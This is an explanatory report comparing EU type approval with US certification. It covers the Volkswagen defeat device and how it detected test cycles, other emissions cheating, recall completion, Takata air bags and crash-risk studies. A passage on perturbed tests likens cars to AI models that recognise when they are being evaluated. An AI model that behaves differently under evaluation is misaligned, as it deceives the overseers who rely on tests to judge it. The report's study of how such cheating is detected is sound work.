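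Old diesel cars have been an early test of the new market checks. In June 2023 the *Open letter to all European Market Surveillance Authorities* (2023) from the ICCT, a research group on clean transport, warned that diesels built to the Euro 5 and early Euro 6 emission standards still emitted high levels of nitrogen oxides on the road. The letter reminded the authorities that they had to test cars for illegal defeat devices. It also cited rulings of the EU's Court of Justice that manufacturers may use such devices only to avoid immediate risks of engine damage or an accident. These cars won approval before the reform, so their emissions provide little evidence of how well authorities examine new models. The letter raises more concern about market surveillance, because the problem had been public for years and an outside group was still pointing it out almost three years after the new rules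 took effect.

An authority that finds a non-compliant car also needs the power to act on it. In 2024 Britain could force manufacturers to recall cars on safety grounds, but it was still planning a law to let it do so on environmental grounds. The UK government was also reconsidering a time limit on prosecuting manufacturers that had installed defeat devices.

### What approval costs

Manufacturers pay the technical services, the authority's fees and the cost of preparing cars for the tests. In December 2025, when the European Commission proposed simplifying the rules, it estimated that scaling back laboratory emission tests at low temperatures would save manufacturers at least €155 million in 2027, or about €15 per car if spread over ten million cars. It estimated that a change to the approval of engines would save at least €263 million more. The Commission was arguing for its own proposal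 and drew partly on suggestions from industry, so these figures may overstate the savings. Even if they are accurate, particular tests seem to add little to the price of a car.

Delay can come from the rules as well as the tests. In Britain, a simple update to the approval rules takes six to eight months and a larger one takes one to two years, plus time to put it into effect. Manufacturers also complain that rules keep changing after they have finished a design. Their European association, ACEA, listed about 130 upcoming pieces of legislation and asked for new requirements to take effect on a single date each year. The Commission replied that approval law already sets a later date for existing models than for new ones, but that it could not schedule laws covering many industries around carmakers' needs.

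The Commission is also considering fewer laboratory tests before sale, with more computer simulation and monitoring of cars in use. The Euro 7 emission rules already combine lighter tests before approval with equipment that monitors a car's emissions on the road. If this continues, European approval will depend more on the kind of evidence that American regulators collect after sale, although the authority will still have to approve the car before it is sold.

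### Technology for which no rule exists

A strict approval system could keep a useful invention off the road because the people who wrote the rules did not foresee it. European type approval therefore allows exemptions. The manufacturer explains why its technology conflicts with an existing rule, describes the effects on safety and the environment, and presents test results showing that the car is at least as safe and clean as the rule requires. This works for cars because the existing rule sets the level of safety to match. A regulator using the same route for frontier models would first have to decide what level to require.

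A national authority can grant the exemption only if the Commission authorizes it, and the Commission must put its decision to a committee of member states. In the meantime, the authority can issue a provisional approval for its own territory, which other countries may accept. This lets a technology start in one or two countries while the rest wait to see how it performs. If the Commission agrees to the exemption, it can limit the number of vehicles, but the approval must last at least 36 months. The Commission must also begin updating the rules so that later manufacturers will not need an exemption. Driver-assistance software is moving into the ordinary system in this way. An amending act listed on Europalov, a Norwegian website on European law, would add it to the requirements for approving whole vehicles.

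If the Commission refuses, the provisional approval ends six months later. Cars built under it before then may still go on sale in the countries that accepted it.

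## How did emissions cheating get past approval in both Europe and America?

The United States lets carmakers certify the safety of their own vehicles but not their emissions. Under the Clean Air Act, nobody may sell a new car until the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has issued a certificate of conformity for it. California also requires approval from its Air Resources Board (CARB). Regulators in both America and Europe had therefore approved the Volkswagen diesel cars whose software cheated on emissions tests, so the 2015 scandal was a failure of pre-market approval on both continents. The American and European authorities differed mainly in what they did once somebody had measured the exhaust on the road.

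### What Volkswagen had to show the EPA

Volkswagen described the American procedure, and its own fraud, in a statement of facts agreed with the Justice Department in January 2017. Each model year, a manufacturer applied for a certificate for every group of similar vehicles it planned to sell. It submitted results from the official test, and it described and justified every feature that could turn the emission controls up or down in response to speed, temperature or other readings. If a feature made the controls less effective in normal driving, the EPA treated it as a defeat device and refused the certificate. The exceptions were features that protected the vehicle from damage or an accident, only helped the engine start, or worked in conditions the official test already covered.

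European law banned defeat devices in nearly the same words. But EMIS, a European Parliament committee of inquiry into the scandal, found that carmakers did not have to disclose such features until April 2016, and that no approval authority asked about them (Gieseke and Gerbrandy, 2017, *Report on the inquiry into emission measurements in the automotive sector*).

American examiners had a better tool on paper than their European counterparts, but Volkswagen got around it by leaving the cheating software out of its application. The EPA relied on the manufacturer's description of its own product, so its approval was partly self-certification.

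### How a car can recognise a test

An emissions laboratory puts the car on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stands still. A driver follows a fixed pattern of speeds. The main American pattern lasts about 31 minutes and covers 11 miles at an average of 21 miles an hour. Europe used a single pattern of about 20 minutes, the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC). Regulators publish these conditions so that every manufacturer faces the same test and any laboratory can repeat it. But *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) points out that a single, precisely defined test is trivial for software engineers to identify.

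Diesel makers had practical reasons to want clean exhaust only in the laboratory. Sending some of the exhaust back through the engine reduces nitrogen oxides (NOx), a group of harmful gases, but produces more soot, which wears out the particle filter. New York State alleged that Volkswagen's filter would have lasted about 50,000 miles in normal use, when the company needed it to last 120,000. Another way to reduce NOx is to inject a urea solution into the exhaust. Volkswagen's subsidiary Audi injected less of it on the road so that it could use a smaller tank and leave more trunk space.

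Contag, Li and colleagues, in *How They Did It*, worked out how Volkswagen's device operated from the engine software and from technical documents that car-tuning enthusiasts trade online. A typical version worked in three steps:

1. When the engine started, the software checked the air pressure and the temperatures of the coolant, fuel and oil. Almost any normal start met the conditions, and the engine went into its clean test mode.
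2. As the car moved, the software compared the distance travelled with the time elapsed. It held up to seven pairs of curves, each marking the least and the most distance a car could have covered at that moment if it was following a particular official test.
3. Once the car had strayed outside all seven pairs, it could not be following any of those tests. The software then switched the engine to road mode, in which it could recirculate less exhaust.

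Volkswagen's software left test mode only when it had ruled out every known test, because high emissions in the laboratory would have exposed the scheme. Staying in test mode on the road by mistake caused the company little trouble. An examiner could therefore have repeated the official test many times and got a clean result each time.

### The engineers who objected

Volkswagen's managers realised in about 2006 that they could not design a diesel that would both meet the new American NOx limits and sell well. Their engineers borrowed the idea for the device from Audi. That May, one engineer warned colleagues that the Audi software was "pure" cycle-beating and that they could not use it in that form. Others took their objections to the head of engine development in November, and he told them to go ahead and, in substance, not to get caught.

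In 2012 exhaust hardware began to fail in customers' cars. Engineers suspected that the cars were spending too long in test mode, which put extra stress on the exhaust system. They used a document to explain this to two senior managers, who each told them to destroy it. The engineers then changed the software so that cars started in road mode and switched to test mode only when they recognised a test. They added a check on the angle of the steering wheel, because drivers don't steer during a dynamometer test. Volkswagen installed the new version during routine maintenance of cars it had already sold, and told owners and regulators that it was an improvement. The update could make a car's cheating software more effective years after the EPA had approved the car.

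### Three cars on five routes

The discovery came from outside government. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT) hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure what diesel cars emitted on American roads. The award for the project was about $69,000, according to slides by university team members Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes tests of three cars fitted with portable measuring equipment and driven on five routes in California: a highway into Los Angeles, a mountain road, and the streets of Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco. All three cars were certified to the same American NOx limit, and none showed a fault code. West Virginia University later identified the two dirtiest as Volkswagens (WVU Today, *WVU study found elevated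 levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles*, 2015).

| Car | NOx on the road, compared with the limit | Official test at CARB's laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen with a NOx trap | 15 to 35 times | Passed, at about half the limit |
| Volkswagen with urea injection | 5 to 20 times | Passed, at less than half the limit |
| Third car, with urea injection | At or below the limit, except about 10 times in the mountains | Not part of the laboratory tests |

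The engineers also drove the second Volkswagen almost 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State. Its emissions averaged six times the limit but met the limit on flat stretches in cruise control, so its equipment was clearly capable of complying. The team limited its conclusions to these three cars and did not allege cheating. But an innocent explanation was hard to find, because a broken or badly designed system should have failed in the laboratory too.

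### How California got an answer

Volkswagen employees learned of the results in March 2014. By the end of April a task force had briefed a senior manager on the fines the company could face if regulators found the device. CARB, working with the EPA, asked increasingly detailed questions and ran more tests. Volkswagen's managers decided to hide the device while appearing to cooperate, and for over a year they offered explanations and supposed fixes.

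The regulators had noticed that the cars emitted more NOx on a test with a warm start than with a cold one. Engines normally do the opposite, because the emission controls need time to warm up. The EPA told EMIS that this was one reason it kept asking questions. According to Scientific American, Volkswagen gave in when the EPA and CARB said they would not certify its 2016 models until it explained the readings. The EPA issued a notice of violation on 18 September 2015, sixteen months after the West Virginia team finished its report.

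The strongest point in favour of the American approval system is the power it gave regulators over Volkswagen, a power that the defect investigators in the ignition-switch case never had over General Motors. The system had missed the device in every model year since 2009, but CARB could withhold the next year's approval and leave the company to explain itself, without having to prove cheating in court. European authorities could not do this, because manufacturers there did not need a new approval every year.

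### What European officials knew

Gieseke and Gerbrandy found that the European Commission and national authorities had known since at least 2004 or 2005 that diesels emitted far more NOx on the road than in the laboratory. Scientists at the Commission's Joint Research Centre confirmed the gap repeatedly from 2010. In 2014 the ICCT published road data on 15 diesel cars. All but one of the organisations that supplied the European figures also sat in the Commission's working group on road testing.

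Before September 2015, most officials blamed the gap on an unrealistic test that manufacturers had learned to pass, and few suspected a banned device, though they had some reason to. In April 2012 the Joint Research Centre told colleagues in the Commission's industry department about a diesel car that met the limits only between 20 and 30 °C. One official called it "a clear case of 'hard' cycle beating". The heads of the department later told EMIS that nobody had shown them the message, and no one followed it up.

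No European authority looked for defeat devices before the American announcement, and none ran any approval test other than the NEDC. Several told EMIS that they had no method for finding such devices. However, the law allowed them to run extra tests, and they had an American precedent. Between 1991 and 1995, General Motors sold Cadillacs whose engines polluted more when the air conditioning was on, when laboratories tested cars with it off. Europe had banned defeat devices in response to American cases in the 1990s. Commission witnesses said they had thought the devices too expensive to develop for ordinary cars.

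EMIS concluded that the Commission was guilty of maladministration and that member states had broken their duty to enforce the ban. EMIS could not compel witnesses to appear, and it accused the Commission of deliberately delaying documents, so its account may have gaps. But its account of the 2012 message doesn't depend on anyone's memory. European officials knew of a symptom and did not look for the cause, but I find no suggestion in the account that they knew of Volkswagen's software and kept quiet.

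### Recalls, buy-backs and fines

Volkswagen admitted installing the emissions-cheating software in 11 million vehicles worldwide. The American case covered about 590,000 diesels sold in the United States.

Germany acted faster to get the cars fixed. In October 2015, less than a month after the EPA's notice, Germany's approval authority, the KBA, required a recall of 2.4 million of them, mostly for a software update. The EMIS report is inconsistent about whether European recalls were voluntary. The German transport minister told the committee that Volkswagen had agreed to a recall because it was about to lose its approval.

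American regulators judged that an equivalent repair could not make the cars there comply, because they had to meet stricter limits. In October 2016, a court approved a settlement under which Volkswagen offered to buy back about 475,000 of them. Owners waited longer than those in Germany, but they could return their cars.

The penalties in America and Europe differed much more. In January 2017, the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* announced a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion, a civil settlement of $1.5 billion and an outside monitor. The payments were in addition to $17.5 billion in other American payments, according to The Local. Two months later, EMIS reported that no member state had fined any carmaker over the affair or withdrawn any approvals. German prosecutors fined Volkswagen €1 billion, but not until June 2018.

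Volkswagen's American payments come to about $37,000 per car. By July 2026 the company had paid more than €32 billion in fines and compensation worldwide, mainly in the United States, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's Norwegian report *Bilprodusenter vant første runde i stor diesel-rettssak*. If less than half of that went elsewhere, the other 10.4 million cars cost it at most about €1,500 each.

### Other manufacturers

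After the American announcement, the British, German and French governments tested almost 150 diesel models on the road. About 90 percent exceeded the limit they had met in the laboratory, by a factor of more than six on average, according to the University of Michigan. In the French programme, only 4 of 52 vehicles met their limit outside the laboratory.

Most of these manufacturers did not have Volkswagen's kind of software, but many reduced the emission controls outside a "thermal window", a range of temperatures close to that of the official test. Some switched them off below 17 °C, which would cover much of the year in northern Europe. The manufacturers said this protected the engine, which was one of the exceptions in the law. Experts told EMIS that very cold air could clog the system that recirculates exhaust, but that manufacturers were switching it off far too readily. They saw no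 technical reason to switch off the systems that clean exhaust after it leaves the engine, once the exhaust was hot enough.

Contag and colleagues found a cruder device in the Fiat 500X. Its software reduced the cleaning of the NOx trap 26 minutes and 40 seconds after the engine started, a few minutes after the European test would have ended. The German authority accused Fiat Chrysler of using a banned device, but the Italian authority, which had approved the cars, disagreed. The dispute went to mediation, during which Germany could not enforce its view. Fiat Chrysler had said publicly that its cars could not detect a laboratory test, which may have been true in a narrow sense because the software relied on a timer.

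American approval missed other cases too. In January 2024 the US government set out a settlement in which the engine maker Cummins agreed to pay a civil penalty of $1.675 billion. The government alleged that about 630,000 Ram pickup trucks from model years 2013 to 2019 had defeat devices. Cummins did not admit wrongdoing. The later trucks are more worrying because, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the agency had told manufacturers in September 2015, a week after its Volkswagen notice, that it was adding screening for defeat devices to its checks.

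### Courts disagree about what counts as cheating

The European Union's Court of Justice has interpreted the ban on defeat devices strictly. In July 2022 it ruled on Volkswagens whose exhaust controls worked fully only between 15 and 33 °C and below an altitude of 1,000 metres. It held that this restriction was a defeat device, and that the exception for protecting the engine could not cover a device that had to operate for most of the year. Volkswagen had introduced the temperature limits in the update meant to remove its original cheating software, and the KBA had approved the update.

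An English court has since taken a narrower view of what counts as a defeat device. About 1.6 million people have brought claims against a range of diesel manufacturers, and the first trial examined 20 sample vehicles from Mercedes-Benz, Ford, Nissan, Renault and Peugeot-Citroën. In *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), decided in July, the High Court judge rejected most of the allegations. She held that a defeat device must sense some feature of the test and be intended to make the emissions controls work better when it does. Showing that the controls worked less well on the road was not enough. Both sides accepted that the cars did not have to meet the laboratory limits in ordinary driving.

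The judge did find against some devices in Mercedes and Peugeot-Citroën cars. She added that under a broader definition she would have found defeat devices in cars from all the lead manufacturers, though most of the allegations would still have failed. The claimants' lawyers at Leigh Day (2026) say that she chose not to follow several key EU court rulings, which no longer bind British judges after Brexit. In October she refused permission to appeal, so the claimants must ask the Court of Appeal directly, according to Claims Journal's *UK Court Refuses Permission to Appeal in Diesel Emissions Suits Against Carmakers* (2026).

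The English definition makes sense as a definition of fraud, since a manufacturer can have honest reasons for changing how an engine behaves in the cold. But it is a weak rule for protecting the public, because people breathe the same exhaust whatever the engineers intended, and an outsider can measure emissions far more easily than purpose. The judge also said that claimants would usually need test data to prove that a device made the controls less effective, and that none of the testing methods put before her was entirely satisfactory.

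### Taking the test onto the road

Europe's main technical response was to add an on-road emissions test to the approval process. The Joint Research Centre had concluded in November 2010 that portable equipment was good enough for this, but the test became a condition of approval only in September 2017. EMIS blamed the delay partly on national governments and partly on the Commission's working group, where car industry representatives made up more than half the participants and kept reopening settled questions.

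The new test came with a generous allowance. The Euro 6 limit for diesels was 80 milligrams of NOx per kilometre, but a car could emit 2.1 times as much on the road, or 168 milligrams. The allowance was to fall to 1.5 times, or 120 milligrams, from 2020 for new types and a year later for all new cars. A Euro 6 car at the average excess found in the government tests would have emitted more than 480 milligrams, so even the looser ceiling required a cut of about two-thirds, though these ceilings are legal limits and not measurements of what cars emitted. EMIS objected that some cars already did better than the final allowance and that part of the allowance reflected pressure from manufacturers rather than uncertainty in the equipment.

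Software can still recognise a road test, although variations in traffic, weather and hills make this harder. Experts told EMIS that software might detect an open trunk or the extra pressure that measuring equipment creates in the exhaust pipe. In January 2017, the Commission therefore also advised authorities to vary the standard tests in ways that manufacturers could not predict.

Checks on cars already in use needed the same change. Before the scandal, manufacturers mostly ran these checks in their own laboratories with the NEDC, the same test used for approval, so a car designed to cheat the approval test could pass the later checks in the same way. The 2018 regulation requires national authorities to test a minimum number of cars themselves.

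### What would have caught it sooner

Even a small change to the official test can reveal a large change in emissions. *Doping Tests for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) reports that a diesel car emitted about 3.24 times as much NOx on a modified version of the NEDC, though its speed always differed from the original by less than 14 kilometres an hour. Another slight variation made little difference, so an examiner would need to try several. A high reading would not prove cheating, but it would help the examiner decide which car to investigate. The same reasoning applies to any product that can behave differently under test, including AI models that recognise when they are being evaluated.

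Experts told EMIS that engine software was too complex for authorities to search routinely for hidden devices. Contag and colleagues later built a program that checked 926 versions of engine software and found possible Volkswagen devices in 406 of them, but they already knew what to look for. The same search would have missed the Fiat timer, which they found by studying that car separately.

Independent retesting was cheap by comparison, with the West Virginia project costing less than a few cars. The project succeeded because the engineers chose their own routes and had no stake in the result, and because regulators were willing to act on the findings. Europe had years of similar measurements and more scientists working on the problem, but its authorities treated a pass on the official test as sufficient.

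Large penalties alone did not prevent the fraud. Volkswagen's managers knew American fines could be substantial, but they continued because they expected to keep the device hidden. A company that sees a 1 percent chance of paying $37,000 a car faces an expected cost of only $370, which may be less than the cost of better emission controls. If regular, unpredictable road tests raise that chance to 50 percent, the expected cost becomes $18,500, and a much smaller fine would make cheating unprofitable.

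## How much of the danger does a recall remove?

Finding a defect makes nobody safer until owners get the faulty product repaired or stop using it. The harm that a recall prevents depends on three shares multiplied together:

harm prevented = share of the harm still to come × share of products repaired × share of repairs that work

Imagine a defect that would kill 100 people over the lifetime of a million cars if nobody fixed it. Thirty have already died when repairs begin, owners bring in 65 percent of the cars, and 95 percent of the repairs work. All these numbers are invented, although 65 percent is close to the American average. The recall prevents

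0.70 × 0.65 × 0.95 ≈ 0.43

of the deaths, or 43. Thirty people died before it, and another 27 die after it. If 90 percent of owners came in, the recall would save 60 people. If the manufacturer had started repairs after only ten deaths, it would save 56 with no improvement in completion.

Real recalls usually remove less danger than this calculation suggests, because it assumes that every repair happens on the first day, that the manufacturer recalls every faulty car, and that the cars owners bring in for repair are as dangerous as the ones they don't.

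### How many owners come in

NHTSA calculates completion rates from manufacturers' quarterly reports, normally using the fifth report after repairs become available. NHTSA (2026) puts the average for vehicle recalls begun in 2024 at 73.4 percent, up from 67.0 percent for 2023 and 61.5 percent for 2021. NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026) gives a rate of 65.8 percent, weighted by the number of vehicles, for recalls begun between 2012 and 2022.

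Even these figures may be too high. NHTSA leaves out vehicles that manufacturers list as exported, stolen, scrapped or otherwise unavailable, and it cannot check those lists. Leaving out scrapped cars makes sense, but some of the excluded vehicles are still on the road. One organisation found that records wrongly listed up to half of the vehicles in transit as unreachable.

Completion depends heavily on the age of the cars and on how soon a repair is ready. NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) gives these rates, weighted by the number of vehicles:

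| Kind of recall | Completion rate |
|---|---|
| Oldest car up to 3 years old | 84% |
| Oldest car 4 to 9 years old | 63% |
| Oldest car 10 years or older | 34% |
| Repair ready within 60 days | Roughly 80% |
| Repair not ready for a year | Roughly 50% |

NHTSA swaps the figures for the two older age groups, almost certainly through a labelling error, because the yearly figures in the same report generally fall with age. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' trade group, likewise reports 83 percent for newer cars, 44 percent for cars five to ten years old, and less for older ones. Newer cars go back to the manufacturer's dealers for service, and those dealers know who bought them.

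Late discovery therefore reduces two of the three shares. This happened in the General Motors ignition-switch case, where the recall came about a decade after the first complaints. Suppose the invented defect had come to light only after 60 deaths, when the cars were more than ten years old. At 34 percent completion, the recall would save 13 people instead of 43. However, 76 percent of the 3,297 recalls that NHTSA analysed involved vehicles no more than four years old.

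Manufacturers tend to take longest to offer a repair in the biggest recalls, probably because they need so many parts. NHTSA reports that between 2021 and 2025, a final repair was available within 60 days in 79 percent of recalls, but these covered only 53 percent of recalled vehicles. About 31 million vehicles had no final repair available for more than six months.

Completion rates also depend on which part is faulty. *Vehicle Safety* (2024), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that owners respond more readily to defects they consider dangerous, such as those in fuel systems, than to defects in seats. Completion is much lower for products sold separately from cars. The yearly averages for child seats, tyres and other equipment ranged from 5 to 57 percent for recalls begun between 2021 and 2024. States keep registers of car owners, but manufacturers often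 don't know who bought a child seat.

### Why the rest stay away

American law does not require owners to get recalled cars repaired, and dealers may sell used cars with repairs outstanding. Manufacturers must notify owners by first-class letter, but one manufacturer found that about 45 percent of owners with outstanding recalls might not be receiving its letters. In recalls of older cars, up to 30 percent of the unrepaired vehicles change owner or address each year. In two surveys, about 40 percent of owners who knew about a recall gave inconvenience as their main reason for not getting the repair.

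More outreach gets more recalled cars repaired. NHTSA describes a toll operator in Virginia that emailed about 37,000 account holders and achieved completion rates eight to ten times higher than other outreach did. Letters from state motor vehicle departments produced two to three times as many repairs as manufacturers' letters alone. *Regulating Product Recall Compliance in the Digital Age* (Pagiavlas, Kalaignanam and colleagues, 2021) studied NHTSA's "Safe Cars Save Lives" campaign and concluded that easily accessible information can improve compliance. But when four states used federal grants to notify owners of 9.5 million outstanding recalls, owners completed fewer than 2 million of the repairs during the programmes.

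Low recall completion rates result partly from leaving the decision to owners, and compulsion works better. Australia temporarily refused to register cars with unrepaired Takata air bags and reached 99.9 percent completion. German authorities can withdraw a car's registration if the owner ignores a recall. NHTSA warns that a similar American rule would fall hardest on poorer households, which more often own older cars and may depend on a single vehicle.

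### The Takata air bags

The Japanese supplier Takata used ammonium nitrate as the propellant in its air bag inflators. Years of heat and humidity can degrade the propellant so that it burns too fast, bursts the metal inflator and throws fragments at the people in the car. NHTSA lists about 67 million recalled Takata air bags in the United States. According to a July 2026 count by BTW Media, the agency has confirmed 28 American deaths, and there are at least 400 alleged injuries.

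Honda recalled some of the affected cars as early as 2008. By 2014 several manufacturers were running recalls limited to certain regions. That November NHTSA demanded that they extend the recalls nationwide, and Takata objected that this could lead to deaths by worsening the shortage of parts. Takata had a commercial interest in a smaller recall, but the shortage did mean that each new inflator fitted in a dry state left one fewer for humid Florida.

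In November 2015 NHTSA took over the schedule. It sorted vehicles into priority groups according to risk, including their age and their exposure to heat and humidity, and directed the supply of parts to the most dangerous first. An independent monitor oversaw the work until December 2020. The early progress figures come from Insurance Journal's *8 Million Cars Recalled for Air Bags; Only 6% Repaired* (2014), Cars.com's *Takata Recall Update* and Automotive Fleet's *16.7M Takata Air Bags Remain on the Roads* (2018), and the last from GAO:

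| Date | Completion | American deaths linked by then |
|---|---|---|
| November 2014 | About 6% of recalled cars | 4 |
| October 2015 | 22.5% of 23.4 million air bags | 7 |
| December 2018 | About two-thirds of 50 million inflators | At least 15 |
| January 2024 | Almost 80% | 27 |

Three-quarters of the 28 deaths therefore became known after October 2015, when the danger was public knowledge and repairs were under way. NHTSA had called for nearly 20 million inflators to be repaired by the end of 2017, but more than 7 million of them were still unrepaired after the deadline, according to SupplyChainBrain's *U.S. Regulators Slam Low Takata Air Bag Recall Rate by Carmakers* (2018). The recall grew by another 10 million inflators in January 2019.

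Manufacturers eventually did far more than send the usual letter. They contacted owners at least monthly, lent them cars, knocked on doors and sent mechanics to their homes. One manufacturer told GAO that a mobile team did 31 percent of its monthly repairs. According to NHTSA, the monitor reported in its final period that about 50 million inflators had been "repaired or otherwise accounted for", a broader category than repairs. Completion rates varied widely between makes. By the fifth quarterly report, Mercedes-Benz had completed only 12.2 percent of its Takata repairs, compared with 70.2 percent in its other recalls.

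The cars left unrepaired are often the most dangerous, because the propellant degrades with age and owners of old cars are the least likely to come in. Suppose the oldest quarter of the cars carry 70 percent of the danger. If their owners get 40 percent of them repaired and other owners get 80 percent of theirs repaired, the overall completion rate is 70 percent, but the recall has removed only 52 percent of the danger. NHTSA's priority groups were a sensible way to get parts to the riskiest cars first, but they could not make the owners come in.

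For the worst cars, even a short wait for a repair was too risky. In June 2016 NHTSA urged owners of certain Honda and Acura models from 2001 to 2003 to stop driving them until they were repaired, after tests suggested that up to half of the inflators might burst in a crash. Three months later a 50-year-old woman in California died when the inflator in her 2001 Honda Civic burst. Honda had first recalled the car in 2008, but the repair was never completed, Automotive Fleet reported. A "do not drive" notice is only advice, and it has to reach an owner who may not have received earlier letters.

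Europe's system of approval before sale did not keep Takata inflators out either. Citroën C3 and DS 3 cars had them, and in June 2025, after a woman died in Reims, the manufacturer Stellantis told French owners to stop driving all the cars that had not been repaired. An examiner testing a new inflator would probably have seen it work as designed, since the defect becomes dangerous only after years of heat and humidity. Approval could have caught it only if the rules had required a realistic ageing test, and without one Europe needed recalls as much as America did.

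### Do recalls reduce accidents?

A completion rate measures repairs, but the number of accidents those repairs prevent is much harder to estimate. The main attempt is by Bae and Benítez-Silva (2011), in *Do vehicle recalls reduce the number of accidents?* Because their American data on individual drivers' accidents covered different drivers each year, they grouped the drivers by vehicle model and followed each model over time (a synthetic panel), comparing its accidents with its recalls.

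The study found that a 10 percent increase in a vehicle model's recall rate reduced its accidents by between 0.78 and 1.6 percent. An earlier version, Benitez-Silva and Bae (2005), put the effect at about 2 percent. The effect was larger for recalls classed as hazardous and for accidents that injured people, and much smaller for accidents that only damaged property. Models with higher recall completion rates also had fewer accidents in the years after a recall.

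*Do Auto Recalls Benefit the Public?* (McDonald 2009) criticised the 2005 version. McDonald was a lawyer for Volkswagen's American company, though he wrote in his own name. He argued that people drive a car less as it ages, which would reduce accidents with or without a recall. Owners who respond to a recall may also be more careful drivers, so a high completion rate may indicate safer owners rather than cause fewer accidents. Both objections are serious because the study could not follow the same drivers over time.

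McDonald also pointed out that American road deaths stayed above 40,000 a year however many cars manufacturers recalled. This is weaker evidence, because many things affect a national total and could easily hide the effect of recalls. Finally, he estimated how many people die driving to the dealer for recall repairs. He assumed that 30 million owners each drive 20 miles, or 600 million miles in total, with 1.44 deaths per 100 million miles. He gave the answer as 4.32 deaths a year, but his figures give 8.64. Either number is a reason not to recall cars over trivial faults, such as a seat belt chime he describes that stopped a fraction of a second early, but a poor argument against recalling a part that kills people.

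The size of the effect is a reason to doubt it. If it scales up in proportion, recalling every car of a model would cut its accidents by roughly 8 to 16 percent. Yet the NHTSA crash survey attributed only about 2.4 percent of cases to the vehicle's condition. Repairs alone are unlikely to achieve such a reduction unless recalled models were far more defective than the average car. A follow-up study, *The Effects of Automobile Recalls on the Severity of Accidents*, suggests another explanation. It found that injuries became less severe during the first year after a recall of a new model, partly because drivers took more care until they had the defect fixed. The warning may therefore protect people as well as the repair, though the warning's effect probably ends when owners stop worrying.

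Insurance claims for fires are a narrower but more convincing test, because they cover only the kind of harm the defect would cause. The Highway Loss Data Institute compared cars recalled for fire-related defects with other cars. Before the recall, the defective cars had 23 percent more claims for fires not caused by crashes, and afterwards they had 12 percent more, according to Insurance Journal's *How seriously should a vehicle owner take a recall notice?* (2014). The extra risk therefore fell by about half after the recalls, which is roughly what one would expect if two-thirds of owners brought their cars in and some repairs were late or didn't work. Such fires are rare, though, at 2.6 claims a year for every 10,000 insured vehicles, and the result may not apply to brakes or air bags.

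### Repairs sent over the air

Carmakers can now fix some defects by updating a car's software wirelessly. In 2024, recalls that used this method for at least part of the repair covered 6.8 million vehicles, or 23 percent of all vehicles recalled that year, according to NHTSA. Tesla accounted for three-quarters of them. In 2025, the figure was 4.4 million, or 15 percent. These totals count a car again each time it is recalled.

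NHTSA officials told GAO that such recalls have "very high completion rates" because owners have to do very little, but the audit gives no figure. An update also needs no new parts and no appointment, which removes two of the main causes of delay. In the invented example, raising completion from 65 to 98 percent would save 65 people instead of 43. It would not save the 30 who died before the repair was ready, since engineers also need time to write and test software.

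Software recalls still miss some owners. In autumn 2026 Honda recalled Acura ZDX cars because of a miscalculation in their brake software. Owners who had accepted the terms could get the new version over the air, but the others had to visit a dealer, according to Dealership Guy. The recall also widened one from 2024, and cars left out of that first recall had gained nothing from it, however high its completion rate.

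A mistake in a software repair can also spread further than one made in a workshop. In 2025 the truck maker Orange EV recalled 20 vehicles for a second time because the previous repair had used a washer of the wrong size, RecallCheck reports. An error like this affects only the vehicles in that batch of repairs, but a faulty update goes to every car that installs it, as a faulty correction to an AI model would reach everyone using that version. Volkswagen's update to remove its cheating software introduced another defeat device, and NHTSA has questioned whether Tesla's update to its Autopilot driving software solved the problem. A high completion rate means little in such cases, because it measures how many cars received the update and not whether the update worked. NHTSA lists both over-the-air repairs and repeated recalls as high-risk.

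## How have the two regimes done with the same cars and the same driving software?

In 2024 about 45 people per million died on the European Union's roads, and roughly two and a half times as many per million died in the United States. This gap is weak evidence for type approval, because death rates differ just as much within each regime. According to the European Commission, Sweden had 20 deaths per million that year and Romania had 77, although both accept the same approvals. Mississippi's death rate is roughly four times that of Massachusetts, although manufacturers certify the same cars in the same way for both states.

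Roads, speeds, drinking, seat belts and the distance people drive all affect these totals. Americans also drive heavier vehicles, built to different standards. The European Union has had rules on front-end design to protect pedestrians since the mid-2000s, while the United States has had none, according to Planetizen's *Inferior US Vehicle Standard Threaten European Safety*. A country could adopt such rules under either regime.

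### The same crash in two kinds of car

In *Comparing Motor-Vehicle Crash Risk of EU and US Vehicles*, Flannagan, Bálint and colleagues (2015) tried to separate the effect of the car from the effect of its surroundings. The University of Michigan and SAFER, a Swedish vehicle-safety centre, led the study, which the car industry commissioned. The separation was difficult because crash records mix risk with exposure. *Comparing motor vehicle crash risk EU and US vehicles*, a summary of the work, defines risk as the chance of injury in given circumstances and exposure as how often those circumstances arise. American crash data also contain almost no European-market cars, and European data contain almost no American-market cars.

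The researchers therefore took detailed crash records from both sides and matched their definitions. They built one statistical model of injury risk from crashes of American-regulated cars and another from crashes of European-regulated cars. Then they applied both models to the same set of crashes, first a typical American set and then a typical European one. The journal version, by Flannagan, Bálint and Klinich (2018), in *Comparing motor-vehicle crash risk of EU and US vehicles*, gives these average risks that an occupant would die or suffer a serious injury:

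| Type of crash | Set of crashes | American-regulated cars | European-regulated cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front or side | American | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Front or side | European | 6.5% | 5.2% |
| Rollover | American | 7.1% | 12.8% |
| Rollover | European | 6.7% | 10.3% |

European cars did better in front and side crashes, which are far more common, and American cars did better in rollovers. In front and side crashes on the American set, the European cars' estimated risk was about a third lower, at 2.3 percent versus 3.5 percent. But the standard deviations are 1.6 and 1.2 points, so the gap between the estimates is no larger than either one. Flannagan and colleagues conclude only that each group "most likely" has the advantage in the type of crash where it did better.

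*Comparing motor-vehicle crash risk of EU and US vehicles* (2015) also found that European driver-side mirrors were better at preventing lane-change crashes and that American headlamps made pedestrians easier to see. The American standard requires a flat mirror on the driver's side, while Europe allows a curved one with a wider view. The difference in mirrors can result from these standards even if American manufacturers certify their mirrors correctly and European authorities approve them correctly.

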